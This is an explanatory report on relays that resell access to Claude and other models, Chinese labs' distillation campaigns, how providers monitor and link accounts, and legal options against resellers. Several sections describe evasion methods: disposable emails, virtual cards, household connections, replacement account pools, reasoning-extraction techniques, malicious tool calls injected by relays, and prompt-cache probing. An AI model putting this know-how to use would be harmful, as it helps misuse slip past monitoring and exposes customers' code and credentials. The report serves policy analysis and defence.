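Relay customers give a stranger a copy of everything they send. Tom's Hardware notes that coding tools routinely send source code and login procedures. Several Chinese developers have claimed that the relays' real business is collecting these records, and that cheap access is meant to attract customers. Qian cautions that nobody has verified whether operators sell the records systematically. Datasets of Claude's reasoning circulate online with no clear source, but they could have come from somewhere other than relays.

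Some intermediaries attack their customers. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites a study by Liu and colleagues of 428 services that forward requests to models. Nine inserted malicious tool calls, which tell the customer's software to take actions such as running a command. Eighteen misused passwords or keys that passed through them. Wu and colleagues found no malicious additions in 3,332 answers to simple coding and installation requests. But these requests contained no secrets, so they might not have triggered an attack that starts only when there is something worth stealing.

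Sharing an account may also expose customers' prompts to one another. Providers often store parts of recent prompts so that they don't have to process the same text again, and they normally keep each account's store separate. When a relay puts many customers on one account, those customers may share a store. *KeyPooling* (2026) examines how one customer could then work out another's prompt by sending guesses and checking which ones the provider has already stored.

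In June 2026, China's Ministry of State Security warned developers that relays carried risks of privacy breaches and illicit data trading (Jiang, *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models*, 2026). It also warned that relays could be used to steal accounts and spy on developers' devices (The Star, *Leaks and backdoors*, 2026). The ministry advised developers to use authorised platforms. These risks are real, although the ministry has its own reasons to keep Chinese code away from American companies.

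*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) proposes running the forwarding software inside a sealed part of the server's processor, where the operator could not read the requests. Customers could verify this before sending anything. The system blocked all four kinds of attack in the researchers' tests. But a relay that makes money from its customers' prompts would have no reason to install it, and the provider still wouldn't know who the customers were.

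Access blocking is only partly responsible for these risks. Willison notes that buyers want cheap tokens as well as a way around regional restrictions, and the relays that Wu and colleagues tested accepted customers in the United States, who could have bought from OpenAI or Anthropic directly. Lifting the bans would therefore not put relays out of business. But an American who distrusts a relay can go to the provider, while a developer in Shanghai cannot, even if she would pay full price for Claude. The ban pushes her towards a company that may be reading her code.

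The provider also loses information it might need. Suppose a student in Chengdu spends a month asking Claude about a dangerous pathogen, a little at a time. If he had his own account, Anthropic might connect the questions, close the account and have a name to give investigators. Through a relay, the same questions might be scattered over 30 accounts, among thousands of other people's requests, with nothing alarming in any one account. Closing one account would mostly disrupt other customers, and the relay could replace it. Qian argues that a terrorist could plausibly use the same route as a blocked developer.

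This harm arises only if the student uses Claude despite the ban. If the ban had stopped him, Anthropic would have lost nothing by not knowing his name. Whether blocking makes dangerous misuse more or less likely therefore depends on how many would-be attackers give up and how many use a relay instead, and nobody has measured either number.

### Lawful intermediaries

Lawful intermediaries can hide their users from a provider as thoroughly as relays do. These include cloud platforms, apps, and aggregators, which offer hundreds of models through a single API. On some cloud platforms, the cloud company runs the model itself, so the provider may see even less. Chang described cloud services as one way around Anthropic's ban.

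Zhang and colleagues distinguish lawful intermediaries from relays by what they disclose. A lawful intermediary is typically a registered company that publishes its terms, issues proper invoices, serves only authorised regions and documents where it sends requests. The relays in their study sold access through their own keys, did not disclose where requests went, and bypassed regional restrictions. None of these differences appears in the request, so a provider has to learn them from contracts and company records.

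Providers can hardly ban all intermediaries. *KeyPooling* reports that OpenRouter, a large American aggregator, handles more than 200 trillion tokens a month for over ten million users, and may have carried about 2% of the world's language-model traffic in May 2026. Cloud platforms and apps serve many more people. Banning all these intermediaries would cut off a large share of a provider's lawful customers to exclude a much smaller number of people.

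A lawful intermediary can be identified and has a business to lose, so the provider can require it to refuse users from certain regions, keep records and answer questions about suspicious requests. Researchers can also study OpenRouter's traffic. *KeyPooling* cites a dataset from CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, that covers 97.5 million requests to one family of models over four weeks. A relay that promises to hide its customers is unlikely to help in these ways.

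Providers could also ask intermediaries to attach a pseudonym to each request, such as a random number that stays the same for each user. A provider could then follow one person's requests and stop serving that person without cutting off the whole app, and the intermediary would reveal a name only for good reason. If the intermediary is honest, this would restore much of what the provider loses by not dealing with users directly. But a relay posing as an ordinary app could make the numbers up, giving one customer a hundred pseudonyms or a hundred customers the same one. The provider would then have to judge from the traffic whether the numbers were plausible.

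## How account monitoring works and why bans are followed by new accounts

A provider that can't tell who is behind an account can still watch what the account does. It knows when each request arrived, how long it was and which model it was for, and it can usually read the text. Monitoring works best against large operations, because anyone running thousands of accounts has to pay for them, connect them and divide work among them, and each task can leave similarities between the accounts.

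### Linking accounts

Some similarities between accounts appear in billing and network records. One card may pay for forty accounts, or forty accounts may send requests from the same server. Other similarities appear in the timing of requests. In February 2026, Anthropic described accounts it attributed to DeepSeek that shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic in identical patterns. Anthropic thought DeepSeek was spreading requests across accounts to get more answers, keep the supply reliable and avoid detection.

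Providers can also link accounts by their prompts. One example from Anthropic is a prompt for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with "complete and transparent reasoning". A business consultant could have written it, but it becomes suspicious when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

No staff could read all this traffic, so providers use classifiers, which are programs that estimate whether a request or an account belongs to a certain category. Anthropic has built classifiers to detect attempts to make Claude write out its reasoning. That reasoning is valuable training data because another model can learn from it how to reach an answer, as well as the answer itself.

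Operators can remove some of the similarities between their accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that used household internet connections, disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards, which made a shared address or card harder to find. But each precaution takes money or effort, and one lapse may be enough to link two accounts, because a provider that sees them share a card once can keep a record of it.

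Once a provider suspects a group of accounts, it can refuse their requests, close them or demand identity documents, as Anthropic may do when it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country. It can warn other providers and cloud platforms. It can also make stolen transcripts less useful for training. For example, Claude now summarises its reasoning.

Anthropic says it tries to trace suspicious accounts to one organisation and act against them together, instead of banning them one at a time. This may take longer, and the organisation collects more answers in the meantime. But a quick refusal can teach the organisation what to change. One laboratory sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting its reasoning. The vast majority failed, and the laboratory built a larger campaign on the ones that worked.

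### Three disclosures

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic made its first detailed accusations, which covered about 16 million exchanges (requests and their answers) through 24,000 accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. One relay network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

Anthropic identified the laboratories from network addresses, request metadata and the servers involved. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. The metadata in Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff, and the timing of MiniMax's campaign fitted its published product plans. None of the three laboratories had responded publicly when the trade site TechInformed covered the accusations.

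On June 10, Anthropic wrote to the leaders of the Senate banking committee about what it called the largest known distillation attack on it, by operators linked to Alibaba. *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026) reports that the campaign ran from April 22 to June 5 and involved 28.8 million exchanges and 25,000 fake accounts. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, adds that the operators targeted Claude's skill in software engineering and in working through long tasks on its own.

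Alibaba did not respond when the Chinese newspaper Global Times asked for comment. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) instead quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He called distillation a widely adopted technique and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder".

Anthropic's report of September 10 accused seven laboratories, including SenseTime:

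| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| SenseTime | No figure | |
| MiniMax | No figure | |

The total is about 190 million, and there is no figure for SenseTime or MiniMax. This may be because of how they operated. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude and that MiniMax set up its own relay through a shell company.

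The June and September figures for Alibaba cover overlapping periods, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. But at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges were not in the June count. If they all took place after June 5, Alibaba averaged more than two million exchanges a day after that date, and neither bans nor public exposure had stopped it. If many took place earlier, Anthropic had missed much of the campaign when it wrote to the Senate.

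The Chinese government has answered at more length than the companies. After American accusations about Moonshot's Kimi K3 model, which came out in July, the Commerce Ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models. It also argued that distillation was widespread in both countries, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

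US agencies had accused six Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation. On September 9, a day before Anthropic's report, the ministry called the accusations groundless and threatened countermeasures, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). In Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026), a Foreign Ministry spokeswoman says she had not read the agencies' reports.

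None of these replies addresses the fake accounts. Anthropic agrees that distillation is a legitimate technique, and objects to rivals copying its models covertly and without permission. But outsiders can't check its claims about who was responsible, since most of the evidence is in its own logs. The American agencies named some of the same companies, though they may have relied partly on what providers told them.

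### Why the accounts looked ordinary

The accounts in the February disclosure averaged about 670 exchanges each, compared with 1,150 in the June campaign. That campaign lasted 45 days, so its average account made about 26 exchanges a day. A programmer can exceed that in an hour with a coding agent, software that calls a model again for each step of a task. If Anthropic had looked only for heavy users, it would have missed the average account.

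At its peak, Alibaba's campaign made nearly three million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. Moonshot, by contrast, forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days through 5,380 accounts. That is fewer than six requests per account per day, and many people send a chatbot more than that.

These averages may understate how much the accounts were used, because a relay's other customers could have been using them too. Anthropic found that some of the accounts it had connected to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

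### False alarms

Fraudulent accounts are rare, so even a fairly accurate classifier can be wrong about most of the accounts it flags. Suppose a provider has ten million accounts, of which 25,000 are fraudulent, and its classifier flags 90% of the fraudulent accounts and 1% of the others. That makes 22,500 correct flags and 99,750 wrong ones, so only about 18% of the flags are correct. If the provider closed every flagged account, it would ban more than four lawful customers for each fraudulent one.

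Comparing flagged accounts with one another can improve these odds. Suppose the provider closes a flagged account only if it shares a payment card or an unusual timing pattern with other flagged accounts. Suppose 80% of the flagged fraudulent accounts meet this condition, but only 1% of the flagged lawful ones. The provider would then close 18,000 fraudulent accounts and about 1,000 lawful ones, so about 95% of its bans would be correct, but it would leave another 4,500 fraudulent accounts open.

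This calculation assumes that lawful accounts the classifier flags are no more likely than other lawful accounts to share a card or pattern. In practice, they may well be more likely to. A company that tests AI models, for example, might send the same prompts thousands of times from fifty accounts on one corporate card, and the provider could wrongly ban all fifty at once.

Operators can also make the comparison less useful by keeping their accounts separate. If only 20% of the fraudulent accounts shared a card or pattern, the provider would close 4,500 of them and, as before, about 1,000 lawful accounts. Most of its bans would be correct, but 20,500 of the 25,000 fraudulent accounts would stay open.

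Comparing accounts does not help a provider catch someone who needs only one. In one case Anthropic describes, criminals stole another organisation's API key and used it for about three weeks to attack further victims. The account belonged to a real customer, so there was no network of fake accounts to find. To catch this kind of misuse, a provider has to recognise what the requests are for or notice that the account is being used differently.

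### Replacing banned accounts

Even a correct ban may achieve little if the operator can open another account. In February, Anthropic reported that relays replaced accounts as it banned them. When it later banned Alibaba's pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

The number of accounts an operator can keep running depends on how fast it opens them and how long they last:

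live accounts = new accounts per day × average life in days

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a relay needs 5,000 live accounts. Each costs $10 to set up and lasts 20 days on average, so the relay has to open 250 a day, at a cost of $2,500. If better monitoring halves the average life to 10 days, the relay has to open 500 a day, at a cost of $5,000. It can still maintain 5,000 accounts for as long as it can pay the higher cost.

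How much the $5,000 a day for replacing accounts matters to a relay depends on how heavily it uses them. At a relay price of $7.50 per million output tokens, a 2,000-token answer costs 1.5 cents. If each account sent 26 requests a day, the average in the June campaign, replacement would cost about four cents per request, more than the price of the answer. At 850 requests a day, the average at Alibaba's peak, it would cost about a tenth of a cent and hardly matter. But an account that sends 850 requests every day is easier to notice, so the relay has to choose between making its accounts look ordinary and keeping its costs low.

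Faster bans also harm lawful customers, because the provider has to judge accounts on less evidence. If that raised the classifier's false-alarm rate from 1% to 2%, the provider with ten million accounts would wrongly flag another 99,750 lawful accounts.

Bans do reduce access when new accounts are in short supply. If the relay could find only 250 people a day who were willing and able to pass an identity check, halving the life of an account would leave it with 2,500 accounts, however much it spent. Providers can try to create such a shortage. After the February campaigns, Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes people had exploited most to set up fraudulent accounts.

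A ban can also succeed if a new account costs more than its answers are worth to the user. A student is likely to reach that point long before a laboratory training a rival model. Closing all of a relay's accounts at once may also interrupt its service, even if the relay can afford new ones. At 250 new accounts a day, replacing 5,000 would take at least 20 days. Alibaba avoided such a gap by having a second pool of accounts.

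Providers can also make new accounts less useful. Since the release of Fable 5.1, Anthropic has stopped new API accounts from altering the parts of a conversation that come before Claude's reasoning, which was a common way of extracting that reasoning. This restriction also takes some flexibility away from lawful developers with new accounts.

Safeguards that apply to every account are harder to evade by opening a new one. Anthropic reports that Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills but gave up because the model's safeguards had degraded its attempts. Zhipu's employees then turned to an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, and to another American company's leading model, because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. Anthropic seems to have protected its best model from this campaign, but Zhipu may still have got much of what it wanted from the other two.

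### Costs of monitoring

Nobody outside the providers knows how many lawful customers they ban by mistake. Anthropic gives no figure in its September report. Some bans hurt an innocent customer even when the provider is right about the misuse. If a relay is using a stolen API key, closing the account cuts off the victim, whose product may depend on the API. Cancelling only the stolen key would do less damage, but the provider first has to realise that the customer is a victim.

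A human reviewer could catch many mistakes before they led to a ban. But at ten minutes each, reviewing the 122,250 accounts the classifier flagged in the invented example would take about 20,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for ten people. The reviewers would also read the prompts of nearly 100,000 customers who had done nothing wrong, so preventing wrongful bans may reduce customers' privacy.

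Anthropic's case studies show some of what investigators can see. One of the Moonshot customers whose requests went to Claude had loaded surveillance data about a single person, including video from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. Anthropic thought this customer was probably affiliated with the Chinese military. Another, an engineer, sent requests that revealed internal code and working login credentials from several major Chinese companies. Requests from Xiaomi contained names, contact details and company data belonging to hundreds of its users, in at least a dozen languages.

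These people had not chosen to send Anthropic anything. The public has good reason to want to know some of what Anthropic found, but investigators could look just as closely at a lawyer's draft or a patient's medical history in a suspicious account.

Some business customers have contracts that bar the provider from storing their prompts or the answers, which might suit a hospital or a law firm. A classifier can still check each request as it passes through, and the provider may keep billing records and traffic volumes. But the provider can't review a month of prompts to see whether they resemble another account's, or show an investigator what someone asked. Distillers would want such contracts too if anyone could get one, but ending them altogether would fail the customers with the best reasons for secrecy.

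### Warning and attribution

Monitoring can be useful even when the operator keeps its access. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign in progress and released a new Claude model while it was still running. Within 24 hours, MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model. Anthropic learned much more than it would have by banning every account on the first day. Before MiniMax's own model came out, Anthropic knew how quickly a competitor could start copying a release and which skills MiniMax wanted.

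During Zhipu's campaign, Anthropic saw the company pursue cybersecurity skills before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, which is useful warning for anyone who has to defend computer systems against that model. Anthropic also learned which of its safeguards had frustrated Zhipu and which of its models Zhipu considered an easier target.

Attribution is likely to get harder as laboratories become more careful. SenseTime did not need its own accounts to buy the records. But it used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs, which may be how Anthropic found out. A company that bought the same records but wrote its software with another model might leave no evidence for Anthropic to find.

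Identifying the laboratories responsible also does little by itself to change their behaviour. Anthropic publicly accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in February, and all three were among the seven laboratories it accused in September.

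## Holding resellers and their suppliers legally responsible

Anthropic can close a relay's accounts, but it can't freeze the relay's money or arrest its owner. Governments can, at least where their law applies. Feldman and his co-authors argue that the US government already has the tools to pursue resellers.

A relay may serve hundreds of customers. To operate, it needs a host to rent it servers, a firm to handle payments, a platform to advertise on, and a provider or cloud company to sell it access to models. A government that can't find the customers may still be able to reach the relay or one of its suppliers.

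| Tool | Does it need a new American law? | Effect on a seller in China |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution for fraud or hacking | No | Slight, unless the seller travels or has partners abroad |
| Seizing servers and money | No, if prosecutors can show a crime | Loses whatever it keeps within American reach |
| Trade blacklist | No | Slight for a relay, greater for a large AI company |
| Blocking sanctions | No | Loses American suppliers that recognise it |
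| Duty on hosts and platforms to check for relays | Mostly yes | Has to find suppliers elsewhere |
| Resale clauses in cloud contracts | No | Loses access if the cloud company enforces them |

### Whether reselling access is a crime

The standing ban on people in China using Claude and ChatGPT comes from the companies themselves, although Chainalysis attributes it to the US government. In a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accused Chinese companies of using relays to breach terms of use. Breaching those terms is a breach of contract, so a prosecutor has to look for a crime in how the relay got its accounts.

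A relay that uses stolen API keys is probably breaking the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and one that invents hundreds of customers to collect free trial credit is committing fairly ordinary fraud. It is harder to prosecute a relay that pays full price through a real person's account and lies only about who will use it.

The federal wire-fraud law covers schemes to obtain money or property through lies sent electronically, and carries a maximum sentence of 20 years. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors need not prove that the defendant intended the victim to lose money, which helps them against a relay that pays its bills. But they would still have to convince a court that access to a model is property. In *Ciminelli v. United States* (2023), the Court held that information a business needs to make its decisions is not property under this law, so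 prosecutors would have to show that Anthropic was deprived of more than the knowledge of who its customer was.

Prosecutors would also struggle to bring a defendant in China to trial, because the United States has no extradition treaty with the country. *“对抗性蒸馏”成新风险，美国拟立法打击AI“薅羊毛”* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, makes this point about hacking law. It adds that trade-secret law has a different weakness, because the provider would have to connect particular answers to particular abilities in the rival's model. Prosecution is more promising against helpers elsewhere, such as someone in California who opens accounts for a relay in Beijing. An indictment might also make the relay's owner wary of traveling abroad.

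### Seizing servers and money

Prosecutors can seize property without arresting anyone. Uren reports that the Justice Department seized cloud infrastructure from Huione, a Cambodian conglomerate that it accused of laundering money for scammers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Scam Center Strike Force Conducts Seizures of Chinese-Run Illicit Scammer Marketplace* (2026) describes a similar operation against Xinbi Guarantee that September, in which officials also froze $52 million in laundered cryptocurrency in one day.

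American officials could use the same methods against relays. According to Chainalysis, the relays that accept cryptocurrency mostly take stablecoins, which are digital coins pegged to a currency, usually the dollar. The companies that issue the main stablecoins can freeze them. But relays also take payment through Chinese payment apps, which an American court can't easily reach. A relay's payments to the provider are easier to reach because many pass through American card networks, but they look like payments for any other software subscription.

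Huione and Xinbi served people who had stolen from identifiable victims, so prosecutors could build on a serious crime. They would have a much weaker case against a relay selling coding help to students. A single closure may also achieve little. The messaging service Telegram purged Xinbi's channels in May 2025, but WIRED reported the next month that Xinbi had rebuilt. The Justice Department was still pursuing it 16 months after the purge.

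### Sanctions and the bills in Congress

The US government can impose sanctions without a criminal conviction. The Commerce Department can put a foreign company on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. Anyone who then sends that company American goods, software or technology covered by the rules needs a licence. The President can also use a 1977 emergency-powers law to block a person's property and forbid Americans to have any dealings with that person.

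The Entity List would probably hurt Alibaba more than a relay, because Alibaba buys hardware, while a relay buys access over the internet, which may not count as an export. Blocking sanctions would hurt a relay more than the Entity List would, because OpenAI, an American host and a card company would all have to refuse to do business with it. But they would have to recognise the relay first, and one that already works through other people's accounts can easily change its name.

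Politics seems to have been a bigger obstacle than law. Uren cites a Reuters report that more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, were about to go on the Entity List in mid-June 2026. The administration held back to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. Uren doubts that the administration will risk the wider relationship to stop distillation.

The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in April 2026, would make such decisions harder to postpone. FDD Action (2026), a lobbying group that supports the bill, describes a public "AI Model Extraction Attackers List". According to PolicyRisk's summary, the State Department would list people and companies that had carried out or directed attacks in the past year. Commerce would then have 210 days to decide whether to add them and their affiliates (those at least 50% owned by them) to the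 Entity List. Congress.wiki's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* indicates that the bill also covers "fraudulent account network providers", a description that fits many relays.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 43 votes to 0, according to The Lobby's legislation tracker, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. It had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, urged that it be passed to give American companies more time to develop their models safely. A more modest bipartisan bill followed in October. It would have the government's standards institute, NIST, write guidance on defending against distillation, according to Johnson (2026) in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*.

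The Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026), in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, describes two objections that some experts have raised to Huizenga's bill. The first is that the bill relies heavily on breaches of terms of service, which are private contracts that differ between companies and can change at any time. The second is that it requires too little evidence before the government names someone publicly, and officials might just repeat what an AI company told them. 何 also reports proposals to limit the bill to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic copying, and to publish a summary of the evidence for each name. Both changes would make the list more credible, though a published summary could show other operators how the provider caught those named.

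Klaassen (2026) objects in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox* that Washington calls it fair use when American companies train on the world's writing, but a "malicious attack" when Chinese companies train on American models' answers. A law against using false identities and stolen keys would largely avoid this criticism, because it would punish the deception regardless of what the customer did with the answers.

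### What the security agencies asked for

The September advisory names six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies believe that the Chinese government probably knew of their campaigns and that distillation is central to how these companies develop models.

Some of the details are doubtful. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI and Anthropic released those models in August and September 2025. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download. These errors are a good reason to want published evidence before anyone faces sanctions, though they don't disprove the main accusation.

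The NSA, CISA and FBI ask American AI companies to watch for warning signs such as new accounts that immediately use their full allowance. They also suggest subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, so that the copied data is worth less. This could harm a lawful customer more than a mistaken ban, because they can appeal a ban but may never find out that they are getting slightly worse answers.

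The agencies ask providers, cloud platforms and aggregators to compare their records, which is more useful against relays. The agencies report that Chinese companies spread their requests over several routes and switch automatically when one closes. A provider that sees only its own route may think it has stopped a campaign when the campaign has just moved to a cloud platform.

Cloud contracts are a good place to apply this. Chang reports that Chinese companies reached Claude partly through cloud services, which suggests that cloud providers may know things about a customer that Anthropic doesn't. Without new legislation, Anthropic could require these providers to identify large customers, forbid those customers to resell access, and pass the same terms on to any lawful reseller. But Amazon and Google both invest in Anthropic and supply its computing power, so Anthropic may not be able to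 press them very hard.

Holding hosts and advertising platforms legally responsible would probably take legislation, because American law protects online platforms from most civil claims over what their users post, but not from federal criminal law. Rules on who rents AI chips would not help much, because a relay only forwards text and can run on a cheap, ordinary server. A host could look for known relay software, but the same software has legitimate uses, and the host can't normally read the encrypted traffic.

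### Beijing's interest in relays

China can arrest a relay's owner in Beijing, and it has its own reasons to dislike the trade. Jiang reports that the Ministry of State Security's June warning was about data leaking out of China and criminals trading in it. Relays also give customers models that Chinese censors haven't approved. Chinese rules from 2023 require many public chatbots to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms, and let regulators block foreign services that don't comply.

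Washington worries about China gaining the abilities of American models, which Beijing has little reason to prevent. Beijing could close relays that serve students and developers while leaving a large AI company's private route to Claude alone. This would reduce everyday use and deprive model makers of some relay records, but it might hardly affect the distillation campaigns that worry Washington most. The two governments' interests overlap more on stolen accounts and malicious software, which harm people in both countries.

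China's experience with VPNs also suggests that prosecuting sellers has limits. In 2017 a court in Guangxi sentenced Wu Xiangyang to five and a half years in prison for selling VPN access without a licence. Nearly a decade later, people in China still use VPNs to reach ChatGPT. If China's government can't end such a trade with its own police, a government across the Pacific is unlikely to end a similar one.

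### The precedent of money laundering

Governments have tried making intermediaries responsible before. For decades they have required banks to carry out KYC checks and report suspicious payments.

Anti-money-laundering rules appear to recover little criminal money. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize or freeze less than 1% of the criminal money laundered through the financial system, and probably about 0.2%. Ronald Pol, in *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020), calculated that the rules cost businesses more than a hundred times what authorities recover from criminals. Both figures are rough because nobody can count criminal money directly. They also leave out the crimes that the rules deterred and the fees that criminals pay to launderers, so the share of money recovered probably understates the rules' benefit.

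For *Global Shell Games*, the political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman ran a field experiment to test identity checks. They posed as consultants and sent more than 7,400 emails to company formation firms in over 180 countries. Of the firms that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification and 22% asked for none at all. Firms in tax havens were stricter than those in rich countries, perhaps because regulators had put more pressure on them. AI resellers might comply with a KYC duty about as unevenly unless someone tested them.

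A regulator would have far fewer places to watch than with banks, because only a few companies sell the strongest models and a distiller needs millions of answers. In other respects, enforcement would be harder than it is against money laundering. Police can seize stolen money years later, but nobody can take back an answer once a rival has trained on it. China also belongs to the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, but no comparable agreement covers access to AI models.

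Small businesses would bear more of the burden. The US Government Accountability Office examined 11 banks in 2020 and found that complying with anti-money-laundering rules took about 2% of operating expenses at the three smallest, but less than 1% at the three largest. The gap could be wider for AI resellers. If checking each user cost one dollar, a homework app with a million pupils would have to spend a million dollars on checks before answering any of their questions.

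A narrower duty could spare most apps. It might cover only businesses that let customers send any request they like to a model, since an app that answers only homework questions is a poor way to relay other requests. It might also apply only above a certain volume of requests. Distillers would split their requests to stay below the threshold, as launderers do with cash deposits. The United States made splitting deposits this way a crime in itself, and could do the same for requests.

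Privacy is harder to protect. American financial firms filed about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity in the 2023 financial year, and the law forbids them to tell the customers concerned. Similar reports about AI use could reveal much more than reports about bank transfers do, especially if they included people's prompts. Limiting them to billing and traffic records would protect privacy better but make some misuse harder to recognise.

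Sanctions can also do great harm to someone who has committed no crime. Whittaker (2026), in *It sure looks like the Trump administration is weaponizing sanctions*, reports that Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge at the International Criminal Court, lost her Amazon account, her credit card and her Microsoft-hosted email after the administration sanctioned her over her work. Blocking sanctions would be powerful against a relay because they can cut off services like these, so anyone on the list ought to have a quick way to challenge the evidence.

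Relay operators would also move their servers. An operator who loses a server in Los Angeles can rent another in a country that doesn't cooperate, probably within a day. Moving takes some money and effort, and a relay that keeps going down will lose customers, but servers are too easy to replace for this to stop the relays. Accounts with OpenAI or Anthropic are scarcer, because a relay can get access to their models only from the companies themselves, a cloud platform or another reseller. Legal pressure is therefore likely to work best against people who supply accounts in bulk, especially those in countries that will prosecute them.

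## How much a competitor gains from copied answers

The case for closing accounts and pursuing relays depends largely on how much a rival developer gains from the answers that get through. Even expensive and intrusive controls may be worth having if those answers help the rival build a far better model, but if they save it only a little work, honest customers face identity checks and mistaken bans for little benefit.

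### From answers to a new model

A developer that wants to distil a hosted model first needs prompts. For a coding model, it might gather a million programming problems, preferably ones with tests that a computer can run. It sends them to the stronger model and saves the answers, along with the model's reasoning if it can get it. It then discards code that fails the tests, incomplete answers and near-duplicates. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who helped build the open model Olmo 3, writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that finding the prompts is now often the hardest part.

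The developer's own model, called the student, then learns to predict the teacher's answers one token at a time. Training adjusts the student's weights, θ, to make this sum as small as possible:

L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is a prompt, yₜ is the token at position t in the teacher's answer, and p_θ is the probability the student assigns to that token given the prompt and the earlier tokens. The sum runs over every token of every saved answer. A token adds 2.3 to the sum if the student assigns it a probability of 10%, but only 0.36 if the probability is 70%.

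The text of an answer leaves out most of what the teacher computed. Suppose the teacher has written "Take the tablets with" and gives "food" a probability of 70%, "water" 25% and "milk" 5%. The developer sees only the word "food". In the original form of distillation, the student learns to match all of the teacher's probabilities, so it learns much more from each answer. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, explains that this method is impossible through the providers' APIs because they don't expose the information it needs. A developer can ask the same question many times to see how the answers vary, but it has to pay for each answer.

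Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) lists another method, on-policy distillation, among those behind this year's leading models. The student model generates its own answer, and the developer uses the teacher model's probabilities to correct it token by token. A company distilling its own model can do this easily, but a competitor with only an API account normally can't.

### What a campaign costs

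A campaign costs the number of exchanges times the tokens per exchange times the price per token. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the company's strongest public model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Interconnects guesses that each exchange in the February campaigns had 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. The low estimates below assume 8,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens per exchange, or about 14 cents. The high estimates assume 15,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens, or 52 cents.

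For comparison, the table includes three training runs on rented Nvidia B300 chips. The Business Times cites an index that put the rent at $7.19 per chip per hour in late November. The estimates assume that each chip does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a little under half its peak speed. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and, much more speculatively, that OpenAI's o1 took ten times as many.

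| | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| MiniMax's 13 million exchanges | $1.9 million to $6.8 million |
| Alibaba's 151 million exchanges | $22 million to $79 million |
| Training run the size of R1's | $8 million |
| Training run the size of o1's | $80 million |
| Hypothetical run of 10²⁷ operations | $2 billion |

The real campaigns probably cost less. They mostly targeted Claude's Opus models. *Claude Fable 5 Pricing* (Bhat, 2026) puts Opus 4.8 at half the price of Fable 5, which would make it more than a third cheaper than Fable 5.2. Anthropic also charges half price for requests that can wait, relays offer steep discounts, and a developer using stolen API keys may pay almost nothing.

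A company that trains on a competitor's answers still has to pay for the training. MiniMax had to build its own model before it could train it on copied answers. Epoch AI adds that MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, so copying hasn't let them skip the research.

Copied answers are a closer substitute for expert labour. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, points out that American developers pay firms such as Scale and Mercor billions of dollars for specialists' worked solutions. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, or some 4 billion tokens, to distil R1 into smaller models. At a hypothetical price of $50 each, that many expert solutions would cost $40 million, while the same amount of output from Fable 5.2 would cost $160,000.

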